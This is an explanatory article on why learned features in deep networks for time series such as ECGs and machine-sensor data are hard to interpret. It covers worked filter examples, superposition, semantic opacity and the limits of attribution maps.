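# Why deep networks that learn their own features are hard to interpret on time series and other high-dimensional signals

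## Hand-made features, learned features and the signals they describe

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a patient's heart rate every second or the air pressure at a weather station every hour. Fulcher (2017), in *Feature-based time-series analysis*, writes a series with a constant interval between measurements as an ordered vector $x = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N)$. The same notation and methods apply to sequences that are not ordered by time, such as an astronomical spectrum or the widths of the rings in a tree trunk. A series may also record several quantities at once, each called a channel. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin, the channels are the leads, which record the same heartbeat from different angles.

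Such recordings get large quickly. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, released 21,837 clinical ECGs, each with twelve leads and ten seconds long, at 500 samples a second. One recording therefore holds 10 × 500 × 12 = 60,000 numbers. A model that takes in all of them has 60,000 inputs, or dimensions, and a signal of this kind is high-dimensional in just that sense: very many numbers per example, each of which means almost nothing alone. (The count slightly overstates what the devices measured. They sampled at 400 Hz, which gives 48,000 readings, and Wagner and colleagues resampled the signals upwards.)

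A cardiologist reads a recording made up of 60,000 numbers by looking at its intervals and shapes. A computer classifying the recording must also convert the raw numbers into quantities that matter for the diagnosis. Either a person specifies those quantities or the computer learns them from examples.

### Choosing what to measure

In the older pipeline, an analyst chooses a set of features, each of which is a procedure that turns a whole series into one number. The analyst computes every feature for every series, which gives a table with one row per series and one column per feature. A simple model, such as a decision tree, then learns to predict the class from this table, without using the raw signal.

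The general features below come from *TSXplain* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2019), which uses them to describe sensor data. The cardiac features are among the twelve listed in *ABMA*, a framework for classifying heart rhythms.

| Feature | How to compute it | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | Cut the series into blocks, take the mean of each, and keep the largest difference between neighbouring blocks | The signal moved to a new level |
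| Lumpiness | Take the variance inside each block, then the variance of those variances | Some stretches are much more restless than others |
| Number of peaks | Smooth the series at several widths and count the peaks that stand out from the noise | The signal spikes often |
| Spread of RR intervals | Take the standard deviation of the times between successive heartbeats | The heart rate varies a lot |
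| Mean QRS duration | Average the width of the sharp deflection in each beat | The beats are wide, which helps to tell some dangerous rhythms from others |

Suppose a temperature series has block means of 20.1, 20.0, 20.2, 23.9 and 24.0 degrees, which gives it a level shift of 3.7. If a decision tree flags every series with a level shift above 3, an engineer can read the rule, check it against the plot and dispute it. Fulcher gives this interpretability as the main reason to use features. A researcher who classifies heartbeats this way may learn about hearts as well as the classifier, for example that patients with congestive heart failure have heart-rate intervals with lower entropy, meaning more predictable ones.

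Experts don't always pick each feature by hand, because software libraries now supply features in bulk. Henderson and Fulcher (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Time-Series Feature Sets*, compared seven libraries, ranging from catch22 (22 features) through tsfresh (up to 1,558) to hctsa (7,730). Users of the larger libraries usually compute every feature and then discard most of them with a statistical filter. *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications* (2016) introduced tsfresh to do this for factory sensors. Many of the features are redundant. In TSFEL, a library of 390 features, Henderson and Fulcher could capture 90 per cent of the variance with four combined variables, largely because two thirds of the features derive from the same Fourier transform. The names can also be hard to understand. One catch22 feature is called SC_FluctAnal_2_dfa_50_1_2_logi_prop_r1,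 which *A feature-based information-theoretic approach for detecting interpretable, long-timescale pairwise interactions* (2024) describes as a form of "detrended fluctuation analysis". Few engineers would learn much from either the name or the description. Still, the feature has a fixed definition that was written before anyone saw the data, and anyone can look it up.

The more serious weakness is that the model can use only what is in the table. Variance, to take Fulcher's example, ignores the order of the readings, so a series and a random shuffle of it get the same value. *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of time-series classifiers, reports that the catch22 set was built from the hctsa features by dropping those that depend on a series' mean and variance, sorting the best of the rest into 22 clusters and keeping one from each. A machine that runs ten degrees too hot from the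 first reading to the last would therefore look healthy in a table of those 22 columns. An analyst can fix this by adding a column for the mean, but only if they already know that overheating matters.

### Letting the network find its own features

A deep network computes features from the raw signal in successive layers, without a table of hand-made features in between. *TSViz* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) provides a small example, a synthetic dataset of 60,000 series that imitate the sensors of a machine. Each series has 50 time steps and three channels, for pressure, temperature and torque, so it holds 150 numbers. Some series contain point anomalies, which are single readings out of line with their surroundings, inserted at random places. A series is labelled anomalous if it contains one. The pressure channel never contains an anomaly.

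Munir and colleagues, who reused the data, report that 10,054 of the 60,000 series are anomalous, including 1,696 of the 10,000 test series. A classifier that labelled every series normal would therefore be right on 83 per cent of the test set, which is the baseline for judging any accuracy figure. The network that Munir and colleagues trained detected 1,511 of the 1,696 test anomalies.

Both groups used the same layout: three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 64 filters, then one dense layer. A filter is a short list of learned weights that the network slides along the signal. At each position $i$ the network multiplies the weights by the readings under them, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and replaces a negative result with zero. For a single channel,

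$$a_i = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_k W_k\, x_{i-k}\Big).$$

The value $a_i$ is the filter's activation at that position. (Munir and colleagues used a variant that shrinks negative results instead of removing them.) A filter with weights −1, 2, −1 and no constant has an activation of 0 over the flat readings 5, 5, 5 and 8 over the spike 5, 9, 5. One could call it a spike detector, although it also gives 4 at the edge of a step, over 5, 9, 9.

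That filter is easy to understand because its weights are tidy and it works directly on the readings. The 32 filters of the second layer slide along the activations of the first layer, and the 64 filters of the third layer along those of the second. The dense layer then combines the last activations into a single score, the logit $z$, which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent. Siddiqui and colleagues show one anomalous series to which their network assigned a probability of 95.76 per cent, a logit of about 3.1.

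Training sets the network's weights, which start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A loss function measures the error on labelled examples and grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. Training uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, the filters compute features that help distinguish normal series from anomalous ones. Each label only marks a series as normal or anomalous, and nothing in the procedure specifies peaks, shifts or spikes as features to detect.

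Other kinds of network differ in how they take in the sequence. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, give the standard forms. A recurrent network goes through the series one step at a time and carries along a hidden state, a vector that summarises what came before:

$$h_t = \sigma\big(W^{\text{in}} x_t + W^{\text{rec}} h_{t-1} + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. If the prediction comes from the last state, a torque reading at step 3 of 50 can affect it only through the 47 updates that follow. The long short-term memory network, a common refinement, adds learned gates that control how much of the old state survives each update.

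A transformer lets every step draw on every other step directly. From each step it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{D_k}}\right)V,$$

with $D_k$ the length of a key. Attention by itself ignores order, so designers add a code for each step's position. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length: 2,500 for the machine series, but 25 million for a ten-second ECG if each of its 5,000 time points counts as a step. The hidden states of a recurrent network and the attention outputs of a transformer are learned features just as much as the activations of a filter are.

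### What the networks gained and what they lost

People working on time-series problems often do not know in advance which features are relevant, as Mohammadi Foumani, Miller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression*. A deep network can be trained without that knowledge. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) credit deep networks with higher accuracy and with sparing analysts the heavy preprocessing that earlier methods required. Gupta et al. (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cardiologist-level Myocardial Infarction Detection in Electrocardiograms*, dropped manual feature extraction altogether in the hope of finding patterns "that escape human notice or domain expertise".

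According to *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026), earlier ECG studies relied mainly on hand-made features, including measures of irregularity such as sample entropy and fractal dimension, until networks that work from the recording itself increasingly replaced them. *DeepMI* (2021), a study of heart-attack detection, reports that convolutional and recurrent networks did poorly when its researchers trained them from scratch on raw ECGs, in part because they had too little data. Adapting networks that had already learned from other data worked better, and it also beat hand-made features. The advantage of learned features therefore depends on having enough examples to learn them from, though some of those examples can come from other data. Hand-made features are still used, as the list in *ABMA* shows.

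Learned features do not come with names. A hand-made feature has a name because a person had the idea before writing the code, whereas a learned feature starts as a number and anyone who wants a name for it has to look for one. Siddiqui and colleagues could print every weight of all 112 filters in their classifier, but none would be labelled with a word such as "spike". In *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty semantic opacity, to distinguish it from structural opacity, which is ignorance of how the computation runs.

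Gupta et al. hope that a network will find patterns no cardiologist has noticed, but such patterns would be even harder to interpret because cardiology has no words for them yet.

### Two questions about one prediction

Munir and colleagues say that nobody can power down a big industrial machine just because a network gave it a high anomaly score. The operator will want a reason, and she might mean either of two different things by that.

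She might want to know which part of the input mattered. The usual answer is an attribution, a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to one output. The full set of these numbers, 150 for a machine series and 60,000 for an ECG, is called an attribution map. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this kind of scoring the dominant paradigm in the field, but criticizes it for leaving out how a value at one time affects other variables later.

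An attribution map must be faithful to be useful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. The machine data allow a partial check because the pressure channel never contains an anomaly, so a map that puts most of its weight on pressure is suspect. Such a map may still be faithful, since the network may have learned to rely on an accidental regularity in the pressure readings. In that case the fault lies with the network rather than the map. Faithfulness is therefore separate from how plausible the map looks to an engineer.

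An operator might want to know what pattern the network detected in the readings that mattered, which an attribution map does not show. De Felice and colleagues write that clinicians may struggle to reason in terms of "timestep 47" but can relate to the "onset of tachycardia", an abnormally fast heartbeat. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) similarly criticizes a long list of attribution methods for scoring each time step of each variable without breaking the explanation down into concepts. One response, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), is to measure how much each filter inside the network contributed and then draw a separate map for each one, though somebody still has to work out what each filter detects.

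Suppose the map for one machine series highlights only the temperature at step 31, and the map is faithful. The network may have used the value of that reading, its difference from the readings on either side, or the jump from step 30. The map could look the same in all three cases, but an operator who suspects a faulty sensor would want to know which one it was.

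## Why a learned feature of a signal has no obvious meaning

An engineer could look at what the filters compute to find out whether the network used a reading's value or its change from the previous reading. The first layer is the easiest place to start because its filters work directly on the readings.

### One filter by hand

Take the spike detector with weights −1, 2, −1 again and slide it along the six readings 5, 5, 5, 9, 5, 5. It fits in four positions:

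$$
\begin{aligned}
(5,5,5):&\quad -5+10-5=0\\
(5,5,9):&\quad -5+10-9=-4\\
(5,9,5):&\quad -5+18-5=8\\
(9,5,5):&\quad -9+10-5=-4
\end{aligned}
$$

The raw output is (0, −4, 8, −4). The network replaces the negative values with zero, which leaves only the spike, (0, 0, 8, 0).

The weights add up to zero, so the output would be the same if every reading were 100 degrees higher. The output is also ambiguous, because an activation of 4 could come from the edge of a step, a spike half as tall (5, 7, 5), or the last reading before a dip (5, 5, 1).

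The second layer makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose the first layer also has a filter with weights −1, 0, 1, which subtracts the reading on the left from the reading on the right to detect rises. A second-layer filter might add the two filters' activations at each position. Many networks then apply pooling, which in this example keeps only the larger value in each pair of neighbouring positions.

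| Readings | Spike filter | Rise filter | Sum | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike: 5, 5, 5, 9, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 8, 0 | 4, 8 |
| Step: 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 8, 0 | 4, 8 |
| Dip: 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0, 8 | 4, 8 |

All three events end up as (4, 8), so it is hard to say what this filter detects. The label "abrupt change" does not fit well, because a lasting fall from 9 to 5 gives only (4, 0). The network may still be able to tell the three events apart, because another second-layer filter can weigh the same activations differently.

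Pooling also discards position. The activations (0, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8) both become (0, 8), so the spike could have been in either of two places. In *TSViz*, Siddiqui and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers and two pooling layers to forecast internet traffic. If its filters were three steps wide and each pooling layer combined pairs of values, one activation in the third convolutional layer would depend on 18 consecutive time steps, with only a rough record of where in that stretch the decisive reading was.

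The table uses two first-layer filters and round numbers, but in the anomaly classifier from the same study, each second-layer filter combines the activations of 16 first-layer filters. If the filters were three positions wide, a second-layer filter would have 48 weights and a third-layer filter would have 96. There is no reason to expect maintenance engineers to have a word for what such a filter computes.

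### Pictures and wiggles

With images, people can sometimes recognise a filter by looking at it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014 for AlexNet, an image classifier. They found that the early layers detected edges and that deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. An edge filter printed as a small picture is dark on one side and light on the other, like the edges people already know from everyday sight.

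A signal filter can also be plotted, as a short wiggle. The weights −1, 2, −1 make a small peak, but the plot does not show whether the peak matters or how long it lasts. Three readings span four milliseconds in an ECG sampled 500 times a second, and two hours in an hourly weather record. Siddiqui and colleagues write that time-series filters have "no direct interpretation" of the kind that image filters have. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, add that time series come from diverse sensors and processes, and often contain no patch or texture that an observer could pick out. A domain expert therefore cannot easily judge whether an explanation reflects the network's reasoning, or whether it has found the properties of the data that really separate the classes. Löffler and colleagues note exceptions, such as the analysis of individual walking patterns.

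A learned feature of a signal is probably hard to name because people can't easily read the signal, not because the data is ordered in time. Text is also a sequence, yet Barez and colleagues report that researchers who inspected the units of recurrent language networks by hand found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. The researchers could name those units because they could read the text. By the same reasoning, a cardiologist has a better chance of interpreting a network trained on ECGs than an engineer has of interpreting one trained on data from a newly installed sensor.

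Even with images, not every unit is easy to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to clear curve detectors in the early layers of an image network, but also to many units that respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs. For time series, Siddiqui and colleagues grouped filters with similar activations into clusters, which leaves fewer for a person to inspect. They left naming the filters to future work, and proposed describing each one by its relation to common time-series operators.

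### The same function with different units

The prediction loss used in training depends on the hidden units only through the network's output, so two sets of hidden units that produce the same outputs have the same loss, even if the units differ. De Felice and colleagues observe that in supervised training, human labels typically give a meaning only to the output values.

Swapping two of the 16 first-layer filters, together with the weights that the second layer applies to them, gives a different set of weights that makes the same predictions. There are about 21 trillion ways to order that layer alone. The number in "filter 7" therefore only identifies the filter's position in a list, and there is no reason for filter 7 to compute the same thing after an engineer retrains the network from new random weights.

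The size of an activation is just as arbitrary. Multiply the weights of the spike filter by ten, to −10, 20, −10, and its activation over the spike goes from 8 to 80. If the next layer multiplied that activation by 0.5, change the 0.5 to 0.05, and the contribution is 4 in both cases. The substitution works for any positive factor $c$ because

$$\max(0, cu) = c\,\max(0, u),$$

a property that mathematicians call positive homogeneity. So an activation of 80 in one filter and 8 in another does not show which of them matters more to the prediction.

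Reordering and rescaling at least leave each unit's feature in one piece. Mixing does not. Suppose one hidden unit holds a temperature feature $t$ and another a torque feature $q$, and the next layer computes $2t + 4q$. Replace the two units with their sum $s = t + q$ and their difference $d = t - q$, and let the next layer compute $3s - d$ instead. The result is identical, since

$$3(t+q) - (t-q) = 2t + 4q.$$

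The predictions are all unchanged, but neither unit now represents temperature or torque. More generally, Elhage and colleagues note that applying an invertible matrix $M$ to a representation and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow doesn't change what the model computes, but gives the representation entirely different coordinates.

The substitution fails if the network sets each unit's negative values to zero before the next layer. With $t = 1$ and $q = 3$, the difference of −2 becomes zero, and the next layer computes 12 instead of the original 14. Elhage and colleagues say that such layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the individual units are special directions and training somewhat encourages features to align with them. The filters of a convolutional network have a privileged basis, but the running total to which a transformer's layers add their outputs does not, so there is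 little point in inspecting its coordinates one at a time. Even with a privileged basis, a unit may not match a feature, let alone a concept.

A feature can also spread over many units, an idea that Barez and colleagues trace to work by Hinton and others in 1986. In the sum-and-difference example, a search for a temperature unit would find nothing, even though the layer still encodes the temperature as $(s + d)/2$. Researchers therefore often look for directions. The 64 activations of a layer at one position define a point in a 64-dimensional activation space, and a direction in that space corresponds to a weighted combination of units. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to such directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also warn that a direction that changes a model's behaviour in the expected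 way may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

Several units may also do nearly the same job. Siddiqui and colleagues found many filters with very similar activation patterns. For any given prediction, most filters contributed nothing, and which ones contributed nothing varied from input to input. Someone who studied one filter on a few series could easily conclude that it does nothing.

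### More features than units

The sum-and-difference example had two features and two units, so the features did not need overlapping directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

A small case has three features and two hidden values. Let the features be a spike, a level shift and an oscillation, with the directions

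$$w_1 = (1,\,0),\qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three feature directions each have length one and point 120 degrees apart. The hidden values are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The dot product of the hidden values with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, so the reading also includes −0.5 times the strength of each of the other two features.

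| What the signal contains | Hidden values | Readings for spike, shift, oscillation | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spike | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A spike and a shift | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None of them | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly, while two equally strong features are each recovered at half strength. Three equally strong features cancel, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could then distinguish a signal containing all three from an empty one. Other combinations also share a code. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three vectors for red, green and blue, and show that a dark red gets the same code as a light salmon.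 Similarly, in a machine signal, a spike of strength 1/3 alone has the same hidden values as a spike of strength 1 with a shift and an oscillation of strength 2/3 each. The code is unambiguous only if at most two of the features ever occur together.

Someone who looks only at the first hidden value will see it rise with a spike and fall with a shift or an oscillation. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. No label describes what such a unit represents well, because it does not correspond to any single feature.

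Training can mix features in one hidden value because sharing can reduce error when the features are rare. Shi and colleagues work through the case of two features that share the hidden value $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). A decoder that reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second is wrong only when both are present, so its expected squared error, summed over the two features, is $2p^2$. If the network instead uses the hidden value for the first feature alone and always reports the second as absent, the error is $p$. For features that occur one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. This advantage depends on the decoder being nonlinear, since the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features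 are.

Elhage and colleagues observed the same trade-off when they trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the networks used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks represented the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

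Larger layers leave more room. For $n$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}},$$

a result known as the Welch bound. Three directions in two dimensions give 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. For 640 features in a layer of 64 filters, ten for each filter, the bound falls to about 0.12. If training got anywhere near that figure, reading one feature would pick up only a little of any other, although many small errors can still add up when many features are present at once.

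These results show that superposition is possible and sometimes useful, but it is less clear how common it is in networks trained on real data. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write of "ample evidence", citing word vectors and the features that researchers have extracted from language models. Barez and colleagues hold that in large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", and their argument is stronger. Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because mixing alone produces them. Shi and colleagues show that rotating two non-overlapping features by 45 degrees makes every unit respond to both, with no information lost. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own, and they note that the extraction methods can find interpretable features even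 without superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their own experiments.

The argument that networks represent several features in shared directions assumes that each feature is usually absent, so it may not apply to every feature of a signal. Spikes in a sensor trace fit this assumption, but heart rate does not, because it is present in every ordinary ECG. A network might represent many rare abnormalities in shared directions and heart rate in a separate one, but only tests on time-series networks can show whether it does.

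### Open in one sense and closed in the other

All the small examples above show every weight and complete the arithmetic, but they don't give the result a meaning. De Felice and colleagues call structural and semantic opacity orthogonal, meaning that a model can have either one without the other. A model remains semantically opaque as long as nobody can express its steps in the variables and inferences that experts in the field use, even if the role of every filter, recurrent state or attention weight is clear.

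One example is an engineer who monitors an industrial system, where a deep network predicts equipment failure from a series of temperatures. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating (the temperature has passed a critical threshold), thermal stress (accumulated exposure to high temperatures), and degradation (the wear that the stress causes). The network computes a vector of hidden values. When it predicts an imminent failure, the engineer can't use those values to decide what to do, because nothing connects them to these three concepts.

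Now suppose that the hidden state follows a simple linear rule, $z_{t+1} = A z_t$, for instance

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the state is (2, 1), the next state is (1.9, 0.8). The second value shrinks by a fifth at each step, and a tenth of it passes into the first. A student could follow the computation by hand and calculate the state a hundred steps ahead. The whole structure is visible, but if nobody knows what the two values measure, the engineer has learned nothing about the machine.

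In the reverse case, a model represents temperature, thermal stress and degradation as separate, correctly named values but connects them through a dense neural network. The engineer can see that thermal stress is high and degradation is rising, but she cannot tell how the stress affected the degradation, or whether the model would still predict a failure if the stress fell by half.

De Felice and colleagues argue that a fully transparent mechanism makes a model interpretable only when its inputs are already the concepts that people reason with. In their example, overheating can be detected by comparing the temperature reading with a threshold, so a network that used it would be fairly easy to understand. Thermal stress depends on the whole history of readings, and a network could compute something close to it in many different ways.

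Whether a quantity has a meaning also depends on who is interpreting it. The filter with weights −1, 2, −1 computes a second difference with its sign reversed, which measures how sharply the signal bends at one point. That description is enough for a signal-processing engineer, but the operator who has to decide whether to shut down the machine would need someone to translate it. For this reason, De Felice and colleagues define meaning relative to the end user. Under their definition, the same network can be semantically opaque to one person and clear to another.

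They also give little weight to cases where researchers examine a trained time-series network and find a component that matches a human concept. They call such matches "incidental" because the training objective did not require them, and argue for building semantic alignment into the model from the start. An incidental match can still be real, and an engineer can test it, but she would have to test it again after every retraining because many different sets of hidden units can produce the same predictions.

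ECGs are a harder case than the temperature example because no single voltage in the recording corresponds to a concept that cardiologists use. They use concepts such as the width of the QRS deflection, which spans dozens of readings on each lead.

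## Why long and correlated inputs make evidence hard to locate

A network that uses the width of the QRS deflection in an ECG relies on dozens of readings together, but an attribution map has to give each reading its own number. That is difficult when the network draws a little evidence from each of thousands of readings, or when neighbouring readings duplicate each other, as they often do. It is also difficult when a pattern, such as a rhythm, is not present in any single reading, or when an early reading influences the prediction by changing later readings. These problems would remain even if every hidden unit had a clear meaning, and they already occur in linear models, where we can read the weights directly.

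### Many small contributions

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every input with a positive weight rises by 0.02 and every input with a negative weight falls by 0.02, each change raises the logit by only 0.0002, but together they raise it by 2. If the logit was 0, the probability rises from 50 per cent to 88 per cent.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. If each input changes by $\epsilon$, the average size of a weight is $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, the logit moves by $\epsilon m n$. With enough inputs, changes too small for the sensor to record can add up to a large change in the logit. In one case, they changed how an image classifier labelled a photograph by shifting its pixel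 values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

For the effects to add up fully, each input's change must have the same sign as its weight. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much. A network can therefore seem stable when tested with random noise and still react strongly to a faint pattern whose signs match its weights.

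Longer inputs usually come with smaller weights, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the weights shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that random noise has the same effect at any length. The aligned change then moves the logit by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.24 for the 150 numbers of a machine series, 2 for 10,000 inputs and 4.9 for the 60,000 numbers of an ECG. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) also found that misleading examples were easier to construct for image classifiers with more inputs, across many designs. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed such examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the networks or the geometry of high-dimensional data is the cause.

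When the evidence is spread this thinly, no small group of readings stands out, even in a perfectly faithful attribution map. In the example, any 100 readings account for 1 per cent of the change. An engineer who restores one reading at a time to its original value will see the logit fall from 2 to 1.9998 each time and may conclude that none of them matters. Even a small attribution error of 0.001 per reading would be five times the true contribution, so the readings would rank highest mostly by chance.

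Some networks, however, concentrate their evidence in a few values. In the machine series from *TSViz*, single readings make a series anomalous, so a classifier that performs well on them must respond strongly to a few values.

### Readings that carry the same information

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every recorded example. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ then make identical predictions on all the data. But their gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4). Which of these attributions is right cannot be determined from the data, because the functions differ only on inputs where $x_1 \neq x_2$, which never occur in the data.

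Each gradient is still correct for its own function, but nothing in training favors one function over another. In a linear model with these two inputs, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If the correct sum is 1, a model that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends with 0.7 and 0.3, while one that starts with −0.2 and 0.4 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. An engineer who trained the model from both starts would get two equally accurate models whose attribution maps rank the inputs in opposite order.

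*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result that training determines a network's gradients along the data manifold, the set of inputs that look like real data, but not in any other direction.

Exact duplication is common in ECGs. Lead III is by definition lead II minus lead I, so a network could reach the same result using only lead III or only the other two leads. Resampling in PTB-XL also makes about a fifth of the 60,000 numbers redundant. Neighbouring readings in other signals are rarely exact copies, but near copies cause almost the same problem. If $x_2$ differs from $x_1$ by random noise with a hundredth of the signal's standard deviation, replacing one with the other introduces a squared error of only 0.0001 times the signal's variance.

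One response is to use Shapley values, which come from game theory and can share the credit between inputs that carry the same information. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, each one changes the expected output by some amount. An input's Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. The result depends on the assumptions about the inputs that are still hidden, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. Interventional Shapley values let the hidden inputs vary as they usually do, regardless of the revealed ones. Observational Shapley values take the correlations into account, so revealing $x_1 = 1$ also implies $x_2 = 1$.

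For the example in which both inputs equal 1 and have a mean of 0, the attributions are:

| Function | Gradient | Interventional Shapley values | Observational Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The observational values are the same for all three functions, so they don't depend on which one training happens to produce. But they give half the credit to an input that the function may not use. Chen and colleagues show this problem with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is not in the model, yet it receives observational credit because it is correlated with the inputs the model uses.

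The interventional values avoid this, but computing them requires evaluating the function on combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots such combinations for two correlated inputs, and many fall far outside the training data, where nothing has constrained the model's output.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, changing the inputs that interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much faster than changing those that observational values ranked highest. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, observational values recovered more of the 40. Two people who ask which sensor reading mattered may therefore need different methods. Interventional values suit an engineer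 who wants to know which sensor the network relies on, while observational values are probably better for a researcher looking for the physical cause of a failure.

### Patterns that no single reading contains

Consider a classifier that has to recognise the frequency of a sine wave. Sample one full cycle at eight points, and the readings are 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71. To test for this frequency, multiply each reading by the matching value of a reference wave and add up the products:

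$$0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.$$

The same test with a reference wave of two or three cycles gives 0, so a map over frequencies has one peak, at one cycle. A map over time consists of the eight products, which rise and fall with the height of the wave, and each is at most a quarter of the total. The map over time is even flatter for a longer signal. A wave of 16 cycles produces 32 identical humps, each with about 3 per cent of the total, so the map shows only that the wave contributed wherever it was away from zero. No single reading identifies the frequency, because a wave of any frequency also passes through the value 1.

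In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) tested a network trained to report which of four frequencies were present in a signal. Each signal had 2,560 readings and combined several sine waves. The network was right 99.9 per cent of the time. For a signal that contained all four frequencies, the attribution map over time was nearly uniform. When they converted the attributions into a map over frequencies, an average of 94 per cent of the positive attribution fell on the frequencies that determined the label, and 80 per cent did when the signals had much stronger noise.

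They also tried a compromise, cutting the signal into windows and mapping the frequencies within each one. The share on the right frequencies was 80 per cent for windows half as long as the signal, 67 per cent for a quarter and 36 per cent for a tenth. A window a tenth as long as the signal holds only half a cycle of the slowest of the four waves, so that wave's frequency is hard to determine. Locating this kind of evidence more precisely in time therefore makes its frequency harder to identify.

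A map over time can also mislead when it has a clear peak. Vielhaben and colleagues trained another network to sort single heartbeats into five categories, with 95.3 per cent accuracy. For a normal beat, the map over time suggested that the network relied on the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope. But the map over frequencies put much of the attribution on frequency zero, which corresponds to the signal's average voltage, and cardiologists do not diagnose heartbeats from that. Frequency zero ranked highest for 44.3 per cent of all test beats, and for an even larger share of the normal ones.

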